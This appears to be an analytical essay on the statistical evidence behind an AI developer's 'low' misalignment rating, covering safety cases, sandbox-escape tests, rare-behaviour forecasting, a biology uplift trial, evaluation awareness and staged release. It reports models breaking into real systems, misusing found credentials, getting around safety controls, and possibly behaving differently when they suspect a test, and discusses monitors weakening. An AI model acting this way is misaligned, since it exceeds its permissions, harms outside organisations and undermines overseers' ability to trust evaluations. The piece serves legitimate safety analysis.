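### The argument behind "low"

The misalignment rating goes back to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It has the form of a safety case, with eight claims that together are meant to support the rating:

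| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| Unknown, severe misalignment in all situations | Very unlikely |
| Harm from unknown, severe misalignment in some situations only | Low |
| Safeguards prevent catastrophe from known misalignment, or from misalignment in some situations only | Likely |
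| Safeguards prevent catastrophe from unknown misalignment in all situations | Somewhat likely |
| The analysis of possible routes to harm | Sufficient |
| Risk from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose | Low |

The result depends heavily on the probabilities behind these words. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is severely misaligned in all situations and a 60% chance that safeguards would then prevent a catastrophe. The remaining risk of catastrophe is 0.4%. If the chance of severe misalignment is instead 5%, which many people would also call very unlikely, the remaining risk is 2%.

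Anthropic gives four reasons for judging such misalignment "very unlikely": its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, its knowledge of how it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. No single reason is judged to support more than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Four independent checks that each overlook a problem 30% of the time would all overlook it 0.8% of the time. If a single fault made all four fail together, the figure would be 30%. A single fault could also defeat the car's separate cameras and radar.

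The seventh claim is the hardest to test, because any list of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe will be less complete than a list of the ways steel cracks.

Before August, Anthropic rated the risk "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. In four of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

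The August assessment covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. For each later release, Anthropic considers what the new model changes, and for Mythos 5.2 it kept the rating at "low". Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. Assessing each model by what it changes saves work, but small increases in risk can add up unnoticed, as they can when a regulator compares each medical device only with the one before it.

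### A test designed to tempt the model

AI agents often work in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the files, tools and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic tests what a model does when the sandbox is weak. The testers give the model a routine task and leave something outside the sandbox that would help finish it.

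Mythos 5.2 made unsafe use of outside files or credentials, such as passwords, in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). O’Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models reach for outside resources in a fifth to a third of cases. The 3.1% is probably lower because it counts only cases in which the model misused what it found.

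The precision of the 3.1% figure depends on the number of scenarios. If it came from 4 out of 129, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 8%. If it came from 31 out of 1,000, the interval would run from about 2% to 4%. Either way, the improvement on Mythos 5 would be real. But the result wouldn't show that Mythos 5.2 is safer than Opus 5.5, because reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 percentage points would take about 120,000 scenarios per model.

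The testers chose scenarios that would tempt the model, so the 3.1% figure does not predict how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. If 1 task in 10,000 offers a similar hole in the sandbox and a similar reason to use it, the model would act unsafely in about 3 of every million tasks. If 1 task in 100 does, the model would act unsafely in about 310 per million. Testers can use the results to compare versions and find faults to repair, but they cannot estimate the risk in ordinary use without measuring how often such temptations arise.

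Anthropic has some evidence from monitoring its own ordinary use of Mythos 5.1. It found that the model got around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions, usually to finish the user's task. That could still mean almost 100 cases per million completions, and it counts only the cases that the monitoring caught.

A less artificial test gave a much worse result for an older model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. If the runs are treated as independent trials, the interval for the rate of such actions is about 10% to 36%. But the runs all repeated one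 challenge, so they don't show how the rate varies between challenges, and even this wide interval may be too narrow for other challenges.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Suppose instead that a developer tests a model on 3,000 tasks that are representative of ordinary use and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, or about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that bound to one failure in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure, and somebody would have to check the outcome of each.

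In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from each trial. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a harmless answer today and a dangerous one tomorrow. Counting failures doesn't distinguish a prompt that fails once in a hundred attempts from one that fails once in a billion. The researchers therefore estimate each prompt's probability of producing the behaviour. For a particular dangerous text, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, without waiting for the text to appear. For broader behaviours, they estimate it by running the prompt many times.

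They then look only at the highest probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict the worst flood in a century, suggests that these should follow a regular pattern. The researchers convert each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along an almost straight line. Fitting that line to the top of the test sample and extending it gives a forecast for a much larger number of prompts. If p is the probability that about one prompt in n exceeds, the line implies

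ln(1/p) = C × n^(−k)

where the test results determine C and k. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore shrinks ln(1/p) by the same factor.

Here is an invented example in which each tenfold increase shrinks it by a third:

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one produces the behaviour when tried once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
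| 100,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 1 million | 1 in 60 |

A developer who tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly see no failure. According to the forecast, a million prompts would probably include one that fails about once in 60 attempts. NASA's method for ten cracks similarly gains information by using the strength of each signal instead of counting hits.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts by a model to gain power, on up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had used to make the forecasts. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That is useful for a warning but imprecise for a release decision, since a forecast of 1 in 60 could mean 1 in 6 or 1 in 600. Small errors in the line also grow as it is extended. If each tenfold increase in the example shrank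 ln(1/p) by a quarter instead of a third, starting from the same result at 1,000 prompts, the forecast for a million prompts would be about 1 in 340 instead of 1 in 60.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts people use, and that the line stays straight beyond the last measured point. People who want to misuse a model break the first assumption, because they keep changing their prompts until one works. A new kind of task can break the second if it contains dangerous prompts unlike any in the sample. Agents also cause a practical problem, because a task that takes hundreds of steps can go wrong in many ways, and nobody can calculate the chance of a disaster from the probabilities of a few words.

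### What 153 novices could show

Whether a model helps people make weapons depends on the people as well as the model. Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone on tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus.

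In the AI group, 4 of 77 participants (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but this result does not rule out that the AI helped.

The trial cannot rule out that AI doubled the number of novices who succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from about 10 percentage points fewer completions to 7 points more, and a 7-point increase would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to over 13%. The trial would have needed about 640 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

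Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI could have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely.

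A trial meant to support a release should set the largest acceptable harmful effect at the start and try to rule out an effect that large, as the IDx-DR trial did with its null values. A standard of "no significant difference" puts the burden of proof the wrong way round, because smaller trials are more likely to meet it and a company could pass by recruiting ten people.

The trial's participants used AI from mid-2025, and Mythos 5.2 is far more capable. Even a larger trial would therefore have tested the wrong models for a decision in November 2026. The result is still a useful warning that high scores on written biology tests do not translate directly into success in the laboratory, but it cannot be used to put an upper limit on how much a later model could help.

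### Tests that the model may recognise

A crack detector processes a signal the same way whether or not it is being tested, but a general AI model can infer from clues that it may be in a test. The company in its instructions might not seem to exist, for example, or a password might have been left somewhere suspiciously convenient. Human inspectors also know when they are being tested, and NASA has found that they do not always perform as well in the field. With inspectors, though, an employer can at least check the work later against the same parts.

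UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider that possibility without believing it. Even if it does believe it is being evaluated, it can still act as it would anywhere else, which Anthropic asks of Claude in its published principles.

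If the model does behave better when it suspects a test, the trials provide much less evidence about real use. Suppose the model suspected a test in 96% of the 3,000 clean trials and always behaved well when it did. Only the other 120 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. They rule out failure rates above 2.5%, instead of 0.1%, so a million real uses could include 25,000 failures. This is a worst case, but more trials of the same kind would not rule it out.

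Anthropic looked for such an effect using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. An investigator with these tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

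This provides evidence that reading the model's answers cannot, because a model may treat a situation as a test without mentioning it. It also makes the problem harder to dismiss. But it doesn't show what the model would have done if it had thought the situation was real, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be judged, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In the four cybersecurity incidents, the models had been told that the systems they attacked were simulated, so testers cannot assume that a model always behaves better in a test than in real use.

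Anthropic's August risk report acknowledges, among other limitations, that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes, and that some misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. According to Help Net Security, the company also accepts that Mythos 5.2's suspicions make its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

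Developers could measure the effect the way DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers on X-rays. They could weaken the internal activity that represents "this is a test", run the same scenarios again and see whether the model misbehaves more often, using random changes of the same size for comparison. If the unsafe rate stayed at 3.1%, developers would have much better reason to trust it. If it rose to 15%, the original figure would have reflected the model's caution under observation. The test would still depend on developers having found all of the relevant activity.

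Auditors could also take a blind test in which they try to pick out models with known faults from among normal ones, as was done with planted shortcuts in X-ray models.

### Releasing a model in stages

Since no test before release can establish whether a model is safe, many people propose releasing models gradually. A company can start with its own staff, then add outside testers and a few vetted customers, and open the model to everyone only if nothing goes badly wrong. The split between Fable and Mythos is a version of this, in which only approved organisations can use the riskier abilities.

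Each stage provides evidence from real work, which laboratory tests lack. A million monitored tasks without a serious failure would rule out failure rates above about 3 per million, if the monitoring caught every failure. If it caught only half, the limit would be about 6 per million. The users also have to be representative. Vetted researchers are unlikely to attempt the kinds of misuse that a public release would attract, so their good record is weak evidence about such misuse.

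Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how incomplete monitoring can be. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. This scan missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth case there, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. This larger scan found the four known cases again and no others as severe.

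Finding all four known cases is reassuring, but by the formula for a clean run it rules out only miss rates above 53%. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may have been unusually alike. The fourth case came to light about seven months after it happened, which may be soon enough to notify a company and repair the damage, but not to prevent it.

Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

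The more basic objection to gradual release is that some harms happen only once. Suppose that a model causes an irreversible catastrophe once in a million uses. In a first stage of 100,000 uses, there is about a 10% chance that the catastrophe happens, with no earlier warning. Otherwise the company goes ahead, and the chance of a catastrophe over the next million uses is 63%. Gradual release works well for faults that appear early and do little harm, like a robotaxi stopping in the wrong place, but it mainly delays the risk of a one-off disaster.

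Defenders of staged release can answer that disasters usually have smaller precursors. A model that is going to misuse a stolen password in a power station will probably have misused one somewhere less important first. Companies can count these smaller events, as carmakers count injuries because deaths are too rare to measure safety by. But this works only if the precursor and the disaster have the same cause. If a model misbehaves only when the opportunity is large enough, a long record of good conduct on small ones would not show that it is safe.

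Companies can also stop dangerous actions before they take effect. O’Rahilly and Kaviani report that simple measures, such as telling the model the sandbox's rules and giving it a way to report holes, reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. Anthropic also uses a system that checks an agent's actions before they run. When harm is irreversible, such a check is worth much more than a perfect record kept afterwards. Testers can measure how often the system misses dangerous actions by feeding it examples in a closed environment.

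A safety case is the natural place to argue that such barriers are good enough, because it has to be complete before the model can do damage. In its risk report, Anthropic separately claims that its safeguards are likely to prevent irreversible catastrophes during internal use. As with driverless cars, the company writes the case, but here it also approves it. Anthropic also asked Claude to review the August assessment. Claude may well catch errors of reasoning, but it cannot independently assess a case about its own reliability.

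A model can still be dangerous when it is withheld from the public. Anthropic decided not to release Model 2, but in its report it judged a catastrophe less likely from outside use than from internal use, where models have more access to the company's systems. The safety case therefore has to be finished before staff start using the model for important work. If the evidence that a barrier works is too weak at that point, the company can still use the model without the permissions that the barrier was supposed to make safe.
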